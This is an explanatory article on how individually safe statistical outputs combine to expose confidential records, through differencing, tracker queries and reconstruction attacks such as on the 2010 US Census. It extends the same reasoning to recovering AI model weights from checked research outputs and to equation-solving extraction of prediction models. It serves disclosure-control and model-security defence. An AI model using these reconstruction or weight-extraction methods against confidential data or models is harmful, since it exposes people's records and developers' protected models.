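# How individually safe research outputs add up: differencing, record reconstruction and the recovery of model weights

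## What is protected, what is released, and why releases add up

A secure research environment is a computing system where approved researchers analyse confidential data and only checked results may leave. Health services, tax offices and statistical agencies use such systems for records they cannot simply hand out. HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* compares them to a secure reference library, where readers consult the books without taking them away. However, results that are harmless individually can be combined to reconstruct the records behind them. A similar question arises when the confidential item is an AI model, meaning the long list of numbers its developer produced by training it.

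These settings are also called trusted research environments, secure data environments, data safe havens and research data centres. Northern Ireland's health service runs one. The Honest Broker Service's *Secure Data Environments* lists the features common to all of them, including that researchers cannot export the detailed data and that staff check outputs before release. DARE UK, a programme that connects British environments, surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 and found that together they support nearly 7,000 active projects a year.

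In most environments the researcher logs in and looks at the data. In a remote job service the researcher sends code, the service runs it on the data, and only checked results come back. *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, gives Lissy, an income-data service, as an example. The EU's 2025 health data regulation, published on EUR-Lex, provides for both arrangements in health research. Article 73 allows only people named in a permit to enter a "secure processing environment" and requires the authorities to review each download so that no personal data leave. Under Article 69 an applicant can instead request a statistical answer without getting access to the data. These rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029, according to Mondaq's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*.

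### Checking one result

An output checker reviews results for disclosure risk before they leave the secure environment. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) describe the routine in *Setting up output checking processes*. The researcher produces a table or a regression and notifies the checking team, a checker approves or rejects it, and often a second checker reviews it too. Most environments check every output. A few check at random or cap how much material a researcher may take out, and Green and colleagues say nobody knows how well this works.

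Checkers assume that the researcher is honest. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a British manual, leaves deliberate fraud out of the checker's job because a checker probably could not detect it and the vetting of researchers should already have dealt with it. Checkers therefore look for accidental disclosures, using a handful of standard checks.

The threshold is the smallest number of people or firms a released statistic may rest on. Three is the textbook value, because with only two contributors, either one can subtract her own value and learn about the other. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, give the example of a block with two residents whose average age is 35. If one of them is 41, she knows that her neighbour is 29. Ritchie reports that most organisations now set the threshold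 at 5 or 10, partly as a margin for error and partly to guard against differencing. Differencing means subtracting one released statistic from another to learn about the few records included in only one of them.

Suppression means blanking out the cells that fall below a threshold. One of Ritchie's tables counts 29 college alumni, 21 men and 8 women. With a threshold of 10, the checker blanks the 8, but a reader can recover it by subtracting 21 from 29, so the researcher also has to drop or recalculate the total. Rounding is a milder method. Rounding to the nearest ten changes the row to 20, 10 and 30, and a reader can no longer tell whether there were 8 women or 12.

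Dominance is the case where one or two large contributors make up nearly all of a total, however many people stand behind it. Ritchie's illustration has twenty amounts. The largest are £2,301 and £624, and the other eighteen come to £300. Suppose that someone publishes the total, £3,225. The person with £624 subtracts her own share, is left with £2,601, and has an estimate of the largest amount that is only 13% too high. Checkers use two tests for this. One compares that error with a minimum, often 10%, and the example passes. The other caps the share of the top few contributors, and here the top two hold 90.7% of the total against a cap of 90%, so the example fails. (The guide itself prints 12.9% and 90.1%, which the listed amounts do not quite give.)

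The usual check on a regression is its residual degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. The common minimum is ten. A regression with as many coefficients as observations can fit every record exactly, in which case the published model is the data in another form.

A checker can apply every one of these checks to a single result without knowing what left the building last month.

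### Secrets as unknown numbers

Suppose that a shop employs Anna and Ben, whose hourly wages are confidential. Call the wages *a* and *b*. The shop publishes its weekly payroll, and the hours are on a rota that anyone can read. In the first week both worked 10 hours and the payroll was £500. So

10*a* + 10*b* = 500.

Many pairs of wages fit: £20 and £30, £25 and £25, £31 and £19. In the second week Anna worked 10 hours, Ben worked 20, and the payroll was £800. So

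10*a* + 20*b* = 800.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 10*b* = 300, so Ben earns £30 an hour and Anna £20. Working out either wage required both totals.

A checker would have refused these totals because they cover only two people. But suppose there are ten employees, all counted in every weekly total, and the threshold is ten people. If their wages are of similar size, no one dominates the total, so a checker who sees one week's figure has no reason to refuse it. After ten weeks with sufficiently varied hours, a reader with the rota has ten equations in ten unknowns and can solve for every wage in the shop.

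A secret can be treated as a list of unknown numbers, and each release as an equation about them. Enough equations fix the unknowns, provided they are independent. If Anna and Ben each work 20 hours in a third week, the payroll of £1,000 is just the first equation doubled, so a reader learns nothing new. A hundred releases may contain three independent equations or a hundred, so counting the releases does not show how many independent equations a reader has.

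Readers can also recover confidential values with fewer equations than unknowns, because they already know something about those values. After the first week, infinitely many wage pairs fitted the payroll, but only 27 are left if wages come in whole pounds and the legal minimum is £12. Ages and household sizes are also whole numbers with few possible values. Ted, who writes a privacy blog, describes the attack on census tables the same way, with each piece of individual information as an unknown variable and the published statistics as the relationships among them. Statisticians call it a reconstruction attack when someone solves many released statistics together to rebuild the confidential records.

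### The same frame for a model

The payroll sum is, as it happens, the basic operation of a neural network. A layer of a network takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies them by a grid of numbers *W*, and adds up along each row:

*y* = *Wx*.

Let the first row of *W* be the two wages, 20 and 30, and the second row be 1 and 2. With the hours *x* = (10, 20), the first output is 20 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 800 and the second is 1 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. The four numbers in *W* are weights, the numbers that a trained model computes with. A large language model has billions of weights or more, spread over many layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers.

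The results that researchers want from such a model have names of their own:

- Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a given input, here the 800 and the 50.
- Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. They come out of the last layer, and a further formula turns them into probabilities.
- A gradient is how much a chosen quantity changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Raise Ben's hours by 0.1 and the first output rises by 3, so the gradient of that output with respect to his hours is 30, which in a model this small is the weight itself.
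- An adapter is a small set of added weights that someone trains in order to change a base model without retraining all of it. In the widely used LoRA method the adapter is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, *BA*, and the changed layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 (sixteen columns in *B*, sixteen rows in *A*) holds about 131,000. A merged checkpoint is the model after someone has added *BA* into *W* and saved only the sum.

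A job on model weights follows the pattern of the remote job service. A researcher outside the developer sends code to the machine that holds the weights, and a reviewer checks the results before the researcher receives them. The results might be a table of test scores, but an interpretability researcher will want activations, and a fine-tuning researcher may want an adapter. The secret in such a job is the model itself. Data services already face a different problem when a researcher trains a model on patient records and asks to export it, because the model may contain traces of the patients' data. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) points to existing recommendations for that case.

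Equation-solving against models is about a decade old. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), took on models that BigML and Amazon offered as paid prediction services. The simplest target is a logistic regression, which turns an input *x* with *d* features into a probability *p* by the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·x* + *β*)).

The secret is the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *β*. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *β*, a linear equation in which only *w* and *β* are unknown, because the customer chose *x* and the service returned *p*. According to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), *d* + 1 random inputs are enough to recover them with high probability, so a model with thirty features takes thirty-one queries. The inputs need not be sensible, since the attacker only needs the equations. The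 survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that this kind of attack took one to four queries per parameter across the model types researchers had attacked by then.

This estimate may not carry over to a language model. Each layer feeds the next, so the unknowns multiply each other and the equations are no longer linear. Outputs also cannot determine some of the unknowns. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Weight recovery therefore means obtaining a model's actual parameters, either exactly or up to changes that leave its behaviour the same. Training a second model to imitate the first one's answers can do commercial damage, but it is not weight recovery, because the imitator ends up with different weights.

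### One person or most of a model

With records, exposing one person is harmful even if everyone else's data stays protected. Garfinkel and colleagues count it as an improper disclosure when the resident works out that her neighbour is 29. Checking each result therefore makes sense for records, because any one release might expose somebody, but it is not sufficient.

Somebody who learned that one weight in a model's fortieth layer is 0.0137 would have learned nothing of use, and nobody can run a model from a scattered one per cent of its weights. The harm lies mainly in recovering most of the model, though a part can still be worth having, since a whole layer may show how the model is built or make the next layer easier to solve. The concern is therefore how much all the releases reveal together, which is very little at first. Ten test scores from a model with seven billion weights give at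 most ten equations in seven billion unknowns, and each equation reveals little about individual weights because each score averages over many questions.

That is probably reassuring for tables of scores, but some permitted results are much larger than ten numbers, and structure can reduce the number of unknowns. The adapter, for example, describes a change to 16.8 million weights with only 131,000 numbers. The checkers' assumption that researchers are honest also seems weaker here. A health researcher gains little by working out a stranger's wage, whereas the weights of a leading model are valuable to whoever holds them, so it would be unwise to plan only for accidental leaks.

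### Exact and approximate equations

Rounding and noise (small random changes to the published figures) turn exact equations into approximate ones. Suppose the shop rounds its payroll to the nearest £50. The published totals for the two weeks are still £500 and £800, but the reader now knows only that the true totals lie between £475 and £525 and between £775 and £825. Ben's wage could be between £25 and £35. If the shop then publishes a rounded payroll of £1,100 for a week in which Anna works 10 hours and Ben 30, the range for Ben's wage narrows to between £27.50 and £32.50, even though every figure was rounded.

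Random noise behaves in much the same way. In the standard attack in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, the attacker writes each noisy answer as a constraint, then reconstructs the data with a linear program, a routine method for finding numbers that satisfy a long list of inequalities. If a service draws fresh noise each time someone requests the same table, the requester can also average the results of repeated requests, which is why Ritchie counts such requests as a separate risk.

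How much protection rounding gives depends on how many digits are kept and how large the group is. In a table from Ritchie, 8,200 of 10,200 people are English. A published share of 80% implies 8,160 people, which is forty too few, while 80.39% gives exactly 8,200. Operators of prediction services also choose how many digits of *p* to return. If a service returns only "yes" or "no", the logistic equation becomes an inequality that shows only whether *w·x* + *β* is above or below zero. When Tramèr and colleagues had only these labels, they had to fall back on retraining a copy from the answers, which they judged less effective but still potentially harmful.

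## Subtracting one released statistic from another

Two statistics are enough to expose somebody if the groups behind them are nearly the same. Ritchie's guide gives the example of a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. A researcher decides that the highest earner is an outlier, leaves that person out, and publishes a second mean of £32,400 for the remaining 15. A reader can turn each mean back into a total by multiplying it by the number of people:

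16 × £49,125 = £786,000

15 × £32,400 = £486,000

The totals differ by £300,000, which is one person's earnings. Both samples exceed a threshold of ten people. They also pass the dominance tests, because the other fifteen people together earn more than the outlier. A checker who sees only one of the means therefore has no reason to refuse it.

In general, if *n* people have mean *m*, and the mean without one of them is *m′*, the missing value is *n·m* − (*n* − 1)·*m′*. The multiplication magnifies any rounding error. If the researcher rounds both village means to the nearest £1,000, the reader gets £304,000 and knows the true figure lies between £288,500 and £319,500, which is still close enough to embarrass the person. In a town of 16,000, the same rounding could make the result wrong by up to about £16 million in either direction.

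Other statistics leak in the same way. Two standard deviations and one mean show how far the omitted person lies from the average. In the village that distance is £267,600 from the mean of the other fifteen, so the person earns either £300,000 or minus £235,200. Ritchie still classes standard deviations as safe, because a researcher would have to publish two of them, for samples that differ by exactly one person and with enough decimal places. He shows that even the mode can leak. Suppose that 50 people have green eyes and 50 have blue, and a researcher reports green as the most common colour. If one person joins the sample and the reported colour changes to blue, the newcomer has blue eyes.

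### Two tables that both pass

A reader can subtract one table of counts from another, cell by cell. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, sets a table of 150 residents beside a table of the 143 who own their homes. The last two columns below were not published.

| Age | Residents, urban | Residents, rural | Owners, urban | Owners, rural | Non-owners, urban | Non-owners, rural |
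|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 23 | 13 | 23 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 26 | 14 | 26 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 65+ | 28 | 14 | 27 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Every published count is 11 or more, so both tables pass a threshold of ten. But a reader learns that exactly one rural resident in her early fifties does not own her home.

A count of one reveals little by itself, since the neighbours probably know who rents, but it becomes a serious disclosure when the tables also include confidential information. *Applying statistical disclosure control*, from OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, gives an example. One table covers 20 people aged 21 to 30, of whom 8 have heart disease. Another covers only the 19 men in that group, of whom 7 have heart disease. Subtracting the second table from the first shows that the group includes one woman and that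 she has heart disease. A threshold of ten would catch the 8 and the 7. But if there were ten more men with heart disease, the figures would be 18 out of 30 and 17 out of 29, which would pass the threshold and leave the woman just as exposed.

Sometimes one table is enough, because a reader can subtract a reported percentage from 100%. If a researcher reports that 92% of 12 rural residents in their early fifties are white, the remaining 8% of 12 is 0.96. The count must be a whole number, so one resident is not white. Ritchie thinks this kind of subtraction may be the most likely for a checker to miss, because the checker sees a base of 12 and no small counts.

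### How such pairs arise by accident

Researchers often report results with and without an outlier to show that their conclusions hold either way. This is unfortunate for confidentiality because the person left out is by definition unusual.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when statistics are published for overlapping areas. Suppose a census office publishes figures for a neighbourhood of 126 people and for a grid square that contains the neighbourhood and one other farmhouse. If the square has 130 people, the farmhouse has 4, and subtracting any other table published for both areas reveals another fact about that household. Duke-Williams and Rees analysed the problem for British census geographies in 1998. The University of Leeds' project page, *Statistical Disclosure Control*, describes their "inner and outer haloes", the zones formed where two systems of areas intersect, for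 which a reader can produce statistics by subtraction. The methods were later used in a project for Northern Ireland's statistics agency, which wanted to publish its 2001 census for both standard output areas and grid squares.

The simplest remedy is to publish statistics only for areas built from the same smallest units, so that boundaries never cross. However, this frustrates users who want to draw their own boundaries. *Methods of Geographical Perturbation for Disclosure Control* (Young, 2008) notes that growing computing power had increased demand for custom areas, and that letting users draw them can lead to disclosure by differencing.

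In health research, a list of disease codes often defines the group being studied. A team might count the patients with any code on its list, release the results, then add a code it had missed and run the study again. If the count rises from 412 to 415, three patients have the new code and none of the old ones, and comparing any other statistic in both releases can reveal something about those three. OpenSAFELY warns that a team in this position may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices before running the study again.

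Two releases can differ even if they use the same code list. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* warns that rerunning a study a short time later may give slightly different results, because patients have moved or doctors have added codes to old records. Checkers may then have to withhold the new results, even though they would have passed if the old ones had not been released.

Subtraction isolates individuals most clearly when one group contains the other. If a count rises by one between two runs, one patient may have joined, or four may have joined while three left, and then the difference in the totals does not belong to any single person. Waiting between runs therefore helps protect patients, because a month of ordinary arrivals and departures obscures who accounts for the difference, whereas a code added the next morning leaves a difference of exactly three patients.

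Researchers disagree about how often differencing exposes anyone in practice. Ritchie's guide finds very little evidence either way for research environments. He argues that official statistics are consistent cuts of the same data, whereas researchers cut and recode data in their own ways and seldom explain exactly how, so differencing is likely to be a problem only within a project. His 2022 paper mentions failed attempts to find real cases by combing through published research. OpenSAFELY's staff, however, came to worry about differencing between projects too. They at first recommended rounding only where they saw a specific risk, but this became harder to judge as the number of projects grew, with different but possibly overlapping populations.

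The difference probably comes from how the platforms work. OpenSAFELY's projects draw on the same patient records and publish their analysis code, so an outsider can read exactly how two teams defined their groups. Ritchie's reassurance depends on readers not having those exact definitions.

### Building a pair on purpose

In the 1970s, computer scientists studied deliberate subtraction in databases that answered statistical queries automatically. These databases usually refused queries that covered either too few records or nearly all of them. The upper limit was needed because subtracting the total for everyone except one person from the total for everyone gives that person's figure. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a questioner can almost always get around both limits.

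Their example is an imaginary college with 12 employees, whose database answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 people. The questioner knows that Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors and wants her salary. A query for the salaries of female computer science professors covers one person, so the system refuses it. The questioner therefore pads the query with other people and removes them afterwards:

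- all women, five people, earn $90,000 in total;
- women who are not computer science professors, four people, earn $75,000 in total.

The system answers both queries, and the difference between the answers is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The description "women who are not computer science professors" is the tracker. The questioner can confirm that the two groups differ by only one person by asking for their counts, which are 5 and 4.

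A tracker like this works for one target. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, which works for anyone in the database and can be any group of middling size, such as the men. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a female computer science professor or a man, which is $119,000, and then of everyone who is either a female computer science professor or a woman, which is $90,000. Together these answers count every employee once and Dodd twice. Subtracting the whole payroll, $194,000, leaves $15,000. (The system will not give the whole payroll directly, but the men's total plus the women's total supplies it.)

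A group used as a general tracker must have at least twice the minimum number of people in it and at least twice the minimum outside it. In a database of 10,000 records with a minimum of ten, any group of 20 to 9,980 people works. Raising the minimum to a quarter of the database rules out nearly all such groups, but Denning and colleagues also give a two-group version that works for minimums of up to a third of the database. They conclude that severe size limits would ruin a database as a source of statistics without securing its records.

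The questioner must know enough about the target to single her out, or find a description that fits only one person. Either is easier than it sounds. In a medical database that the paper cites, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients.

A human checker would probably wonder why anyone wanted figures for women other than computer science professors. But a researcher may have a good reason to report pay for all women and then for women outside one small department, and subtracting one total from the other still reveals the combined pay of the women in that department.

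### Raising the threshold

Ten is now a common threshold, though there is little documented support for that particular number. According to *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, last modified in January 2026, reviewers at UK LLC, another British research environment, reject any file that contains a count below ten, including zero.

Ritchie traces the threshold of ten to a secure research laboratory at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency. Until 2003 the laboratory used a threshold of three, as the agency's official statistics did, but its staff felt this was too low and did not show that they took output control seriously. Simulations with random data had suggested that the chance of differencing was negligible with a threshold above five, though nobody has those simulations any more. One researcher was already using ten as a personal rule, a straw poll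 suggested that other users would accept it, and the laboratory adopted it. Ritchie says other organisations then followed mainly because everyone else was using ten.

The argument for a higher threshold is that larger groups are less likely to differ by exactly one person, though it can still happen with cells of 23 and 24 people, just as with cells of 3 and 4. Ritchie tested this by simulating 16,000 pairs of tables like the residents and homeowners tables above for each combination of sample size and threshold. The figures below are the share of pairs in which subtraction exposed nothing, under two definitions of "exposed".

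| What counts as exposed | Records | Threshold 3 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 15 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cell of one or two people | 500 | 5% | 33% | 45% | 52% |
| A cell of one or two people | 5,000 | 65% | 65% | 66% | 78% |
| Any cell below the threshold | 500 | 5% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Any cell below the threshold | 5,000 | 65% | 31% | 21% | 20% |

A higher threshold helps keep single people and pairs from appearing, though with 5,000 records, raising it from three to ten had almost no effect. Some organisations apply a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to work out any count below their threshold. Raising the threshold makes that standard harder to meet, because a difference of 12, which is acceptable under a threshold of ten, becomes a breach under a threshold of 30.

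Fully protecting the resident and homeowner counts would mean suppressing nearly all of them. Leaving the totals aside, the threshold would have to reach 28 to suppress at least one cell in every pair that differs by one or two, and only one of the sixteen published counts would remain.

Ritchie's results on real data were milder. He ran the same tests on two samples from a labour force survey, with about 19,000 and 4,900 people, and on a file of 686 charity records. Subtracting a subset never exposed a cell of one or two. Complements did so in 13% of the implied cells for the smaller survey sample and 60% for the charities. He suggests that better instructions for researchers and checkers might prevent more of these exposures than any threshold. He found no evidence that a threshold of ten is better or worse than the alternatives.

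### Hiding more cells

Suppression has to stop readers from recovering a hidden cell by subtraction within one table before it can stop them from doing so across two. In the alumni table from Ritchie's guide, the researcher can hide the count of 8 college women and keep the totals unchanged by also blanking other cells that would be safe by themselves. This is called complementary or secondary suppression.

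The guide's version blanks the counts of men and women in both small rows, colleges and vocational schools. It still shows the totals, 251 men and 116 women, and the university row, 212 men and 104 women. That leaves 39 men and 12 women split between two rows with totals of 29 and 22. The number of college women could be anything from 0 to 12, and each possible value determines the other three blanked cells. Someone who guesses that the two women's counts were the ones below the threshold of ten can narrow this to between 3 and 9.

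Ritchie lists as an advantage of this method that nobody can unpick it. His own table shows how somebody could, because it blanks the counts and leaves the average salaries in place. University women average £40,473, college women £39,632 and vocational school women £40,241. The true average for all 116 women is £40,407. (The guide prints £40,115, which is the plain average of the three rows and ignores their sizes.) With *w* college women,

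104 × 40,473 + *w* × 39,632 + (12 − *w*) × 40,241 = 116 × 40,407,

and *w* comes out as exactly 8. The guide does call it good practice to remove the figures attached to blanked cells. In this table that step is essential, and a checker who looked only at the counts would miss it.

Recalculating a total to leave out a suppressed count doesn't protect that count if another table of the same people gives the full total. In an example from Ritchie's 2022 paper, a table of education blanks any count below five. It lists 36 people aged 60 to 64 without a degree and leaves the number with a degree blank, and the researcher has adjusted the row total to 36. But a table of urban and rural residents gives 40 people in that age group, so four have degrees. A threshold of three would have left the four visible, and a threshold of 15 would have blanked the rural column and removed the total of 40.

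Statistical agencies can use complementary suppression because they plan a fixed set of tables in advance and can check them together. Ritchie does not generally recommend it for research, where nobody knows which table will come next.

### Rounding, and the one-person gap

Researchers using OpenSAFELY first suppress every count of 7 or fewer, then round the rest to the nearest 5. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) explains why the cut-off rose from 5 to 7. A count rounded to 5 normally stands for anything from 3 to 7, but under the old cut-off researchers had already suppressed the 3s, 4s and 5s, so a published 5 could only be a 6 or a 7. With the cut-off at 7, the smallest published count is 10, which stands for anything from 8 to 12, and every larger published count also has five possible values.

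What a reader can learn about a difference of one depends on the values of the two counts and on what else the reader knows.

| True counts | Published counts | What the reader knows | Possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 10 and 10 | The smaller group is part of the larger | 0 to 4 |
| 13 and 12 | 15 and 10 | The smaller group is part of the larger | 1 to 9 |
| 13 and 12 | 15 and 10 | At most one person joined between two runs | exactly 1 |

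One pair of neighbouring numbers in five straddles a rounding boundary, as 12 and 13 do when they become 10 and 15. The published difference of 5 then proves that the true counts differ, but not by how many people. That is usually enough protection. OpenSAFELY says that checkers don't need to compare successive versions of a fully rounded report, since no small increases can appear. The last row is an exception because a family doctor who knows that only one patient can have joined a small group since the last report can see 10 become 15 and work out that the true counts are 12 and 13. Nobody could know that about a national total, but somebody might know it about a rare condition in one age band.

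Rounding can also fail to hide exact counts when a reader can compare the rounded cells with a separately rounded total. Suppose that four cells each contain 12 people and a researcher rounds every count to the nearest 5. She publishes each cell as 10 and the total, 48, as 50. A cell published as 10 contains at most 12 people, so the four cells together contain at most 48. A total published as 50 must be at least 48, so every cell contains exactly 12. OpenSAFELY avoids this by telling researchers to add up the rounded counts, which gives a total of 40. But if a second table puts the same 48 people in a single cell, that cell would still be published as 50, and a reader could make the same deduction.

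Releasing the same count under two kinds of rounding can also reveal it exactly. For rates, OpenSAFELY suggests "midpoint 6" rounding, in which 0 stays 0, counts from 1 to 6 become 3, counts from 7 to 12 become 9, and counts from 13 to 18 become 15. This avoids blanks in rate calculations, and the errors average out. A true count of 18 becomes 15 under midpoint 6, which means it is between 13 and 18. Rounded to the nearest 5, it becomes 20, which means it is between 18 and 22. A reader with both figures knows the count is 18, the only number in both ranges. OpenSAFELY warns researchers to round all their results to the same base.

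Random changes to the counts avoid these fixed boundaries. ONS's *Comparison of post-tabular statistical disclosure control methods* (2024) compares a threshold of ten with rounding to 5 against cell key perturbation, which gives every record a permanent random number. When the software counts the people in a cell, it combines their random numbers and uses the result to decide whether to shift the published count slightly. The same group of people always gets the same shift, so requesting a table repeatedly does not help the reader. Adding one person changes the combined number, and usually the shift as well, so true counts of 12 and 11 might be published as 11 and 13, and a reader who subtracts them gets minus 2 instead of 1.

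ONS generally recommends this method and attributes its protection against differencing to these inconsistencies. It accepts, though, that the threshold with rounding may suit particularly sensitive data, or series that need to match earlier releases. Ritchie's guide points out that the totals in perturbed tables do not add up, and that readers may mistake the altered counts for real ones.

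## Solving many tables at once

A reader who has dozens of tables about the same people can treat the figures as constraints and search for every list of records that satisfies all of them, rather than subtracting the tables in pairs. If only one list fits, it is the confidential file. If several fit, the reader still learns whatever they have in common.

### A block of five people

Garfinkel and colleagues teach the method on a fictional block of seven residents, but five are enough to show the steps. Suppose a statistics office publishes a table of ages for a block of five and withholds the row for men because it covers fewer than three people.

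| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Women and girls | 3 | 34 | 37 |
| Men and boys | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Adults, 18 and over | 4 | 46 | 48 |

The reader starts with the three women, whose ages add up to 3 × 37 = 111. The middle woman is 34, so the other two ages add up to 77, and the younger is at most 34. There are 35 such pairs, from 0 and 77 to 34 and 43.

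Withholding the men's row does little to protect the men. Subtracting the three women from the five residents leaves two men, whose ages add up to 200 − 111 = 89. The median for all five residents is also 34, so one man must be 34 or younger and the other 34 or older. That gives 35 possible pairs of men, from 0 and 89 to 34 and 55. Each can go with any of the 35 pairs of women, so 35 × 35 = 1,225 lists fit the table so far.

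The adults' row removes nearly all of them. Four adults with a mean age of 48 have a total of 192, so the only child is 200 − 192 = 8 years old. If the child is a girl, the oldest woman is 69 and the younger man is somewhere between 18 and 34. If the child is a boy, the other man is 81 and the youngest woman is somewhere between 18 and 34. That leaves 34 lists. The adults' median of 46 means that the two middle adults have ages adding up to 92. One of them is the woman of 34, so the other is 58, and only two lists survive:

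- a girl of 8, a man of 31, a woman of 34, a man of 58 and a woman of 69;
- a boy of 8, a woman of 19, a woman of 34, a woman of 58 and a man of 81.

Anyone who has seen the child in the street can pick the right one. A stranger can't, but still knows for certain that the block has an 8-year-old child, a 34-year-old woman and a 58-year-old.

A computer does the same thing with larger blocks by treating the number of residents of each possible kind (women of 34, boys of 8 and so on) as an unknown. Each published head count is the sum of some of these unknowns, and each unknown must be zero or a positive whole number. Finding whole numbers that satisfy constraints like these is called integer programming, and commercial software does it routinely.

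### How much error would stop the attack

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how inaccurate published answers must be to prevent reconstruction. Their database is as simple as possible. It holds *n* people, each with one secret bit, 0 or 1, such as whether the person has a disease. A query names a subset of the people, and the true answer is the number of ones among them. The service may distort its answers in any way it likes, as long as no answer is wrong by more than *E*. The attacker knows who is in each subset. Dinur and Nissim proved two results:

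- If the attacker can ask about all 2ⁿ subsets, she can build a list that differs from the true one in at most 4*E* places. An error that grows more slowly than *n* therefore leaves nearly every bit exposed in a large database.
- If the number of queries and the computing time may grow only as a polynomial in *n*, the attack still works when *E* grows more slowly than √*n*. About *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen subsets are enough. With very high probability the attacker recovers all but a small fraction of the bits, and for large enough *n* that fraction can be as small as she likes.

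The result for all subsets has a short proof. The attacker goes through every possible list of *n* bits and discards any list whose count differs from the service's answer by more than *E* on at least one subset. The true list always survives because the service's errors never exceed *E*, so at least one list remains. She picks one of the remaining lists, called *c*.

The attacker asked about every subset, so she asked about the people whose true bit is 0 and the people whose true bit is 1, even though she does not know who belongs to either group. The true count for the first group is zero, so the service's answer was at most *E*. Since *c* survived, its own count for this group is within *E* of that answer, so *c* wrongly assigns a 1 to at most 2*E* of these people. For the second group, the service's answer is within *E* of the number of people in it, and the count from *c* is within *E*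 of the answer, so *c* wrongly assigns a 0 to at most 2*E* of them. Altogether *c* is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 25, she gets at least 900 bits right. Tossing a coin would get about 500 right.

Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, so the polynomial result matters more in practice. The √*n* arises because mistakes partly cancel in random subsets. Suppose a candidate is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 people, with 50 false ones and 50 false zeros. In a random subset, the candidate's count typically misses the true count by about 5, which is half of √100. Random queries soon expose the bad candidate if the service's errors are much smaller than that, but much larger errors hide the candidate's mistakes.

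Searching through whole-number candidates could still take impossibly long. Dinur and Nissim avoided the search by letting each person's bit be any fraction between 0 and 1. Each answer, like each rounded payroll, sets a lower and an upper limit on a sum, and a linear program can find fractions that respect all the limits in a reasonable time. The attacker then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. She gets a few bits wrong because she allowed fractions.

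Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, describe the theorem as the death knell for statistical agencies' usual methods. This overstates the theorem, because Dinur and Nissim's attacker asks about all subsets or random ones, whereas an agency chooses its tables in advance and sorts people by a few fixed characteristics. Researchers still had to test whether real tables contain enough independent figures to reconstruct the records.

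### The 2010 US Census

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Most of the team worked or had worked at the Census Bureau, which was defending its decision to replace its old protections, so critics had reason to examine the results closely.

Before tabulating the 2010 returns, the Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the resulting file of 308,745,538 people confidential. Researchers could get a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the same file, most of them for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

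| Area | Number of tables | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | Total population |
| Block | 2 | Race |
| Block | 2 | Hispanic origin by race |
| Block | 2 | Race, and Hispanic origin by race, for adults |
| Block | 1 | Sex by age band |
| Block | 9 | Sex by age band, separately for racial and ethnic groups |
| Block | 1 | Sex by single year of age, for the young |
| Tract | 1 | Sex by single year of age |
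| Tract | 15 | Sex by single year of age, separately for racial and ethnic groups |

A tract is a group of neighbouring blocks, ideally with about 4,000 people. Excluding empty areas, these tables contain 5.0 billion linearly independent figures, about sixteen per resident.

No single table fully describes the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, but three tables together do, and combining them takes only a minute. One shows a single resident, who is White, another shows a White man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows nobody of Hispanic origin. Reconstructing a block of 16 people in Alabama takes more tables. The table of sex by age lists one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the version for non-Hispanic White residents, so anyone who knows his name and age can add his race and ethnicity. The software confirms that only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for that block.

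For the whole country, the team wrote every published count as a sum over unknown records and used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the first list of records that fitted the counts in each tract and block. Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, with single-year bands up to age 21. Solutions can therefore differ only in the race and ethnicity attached to each person and the exact age within a band.

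A list that fits the published tables may not be the right one. The team therefore used the solver to find each block's "solution variability", the largest share of records in which two lists that fit the tables can differ. Anyone can calculate it from the published tables alone. With ages grouped into bands, it was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, so an outsider can prove that her list for those blocks matches the Bureau's swapped file. These blocks are mostly small and held 97 million people, about a third of the population. Over the whole country, at most 20.1% of records could differ from the swapped file.

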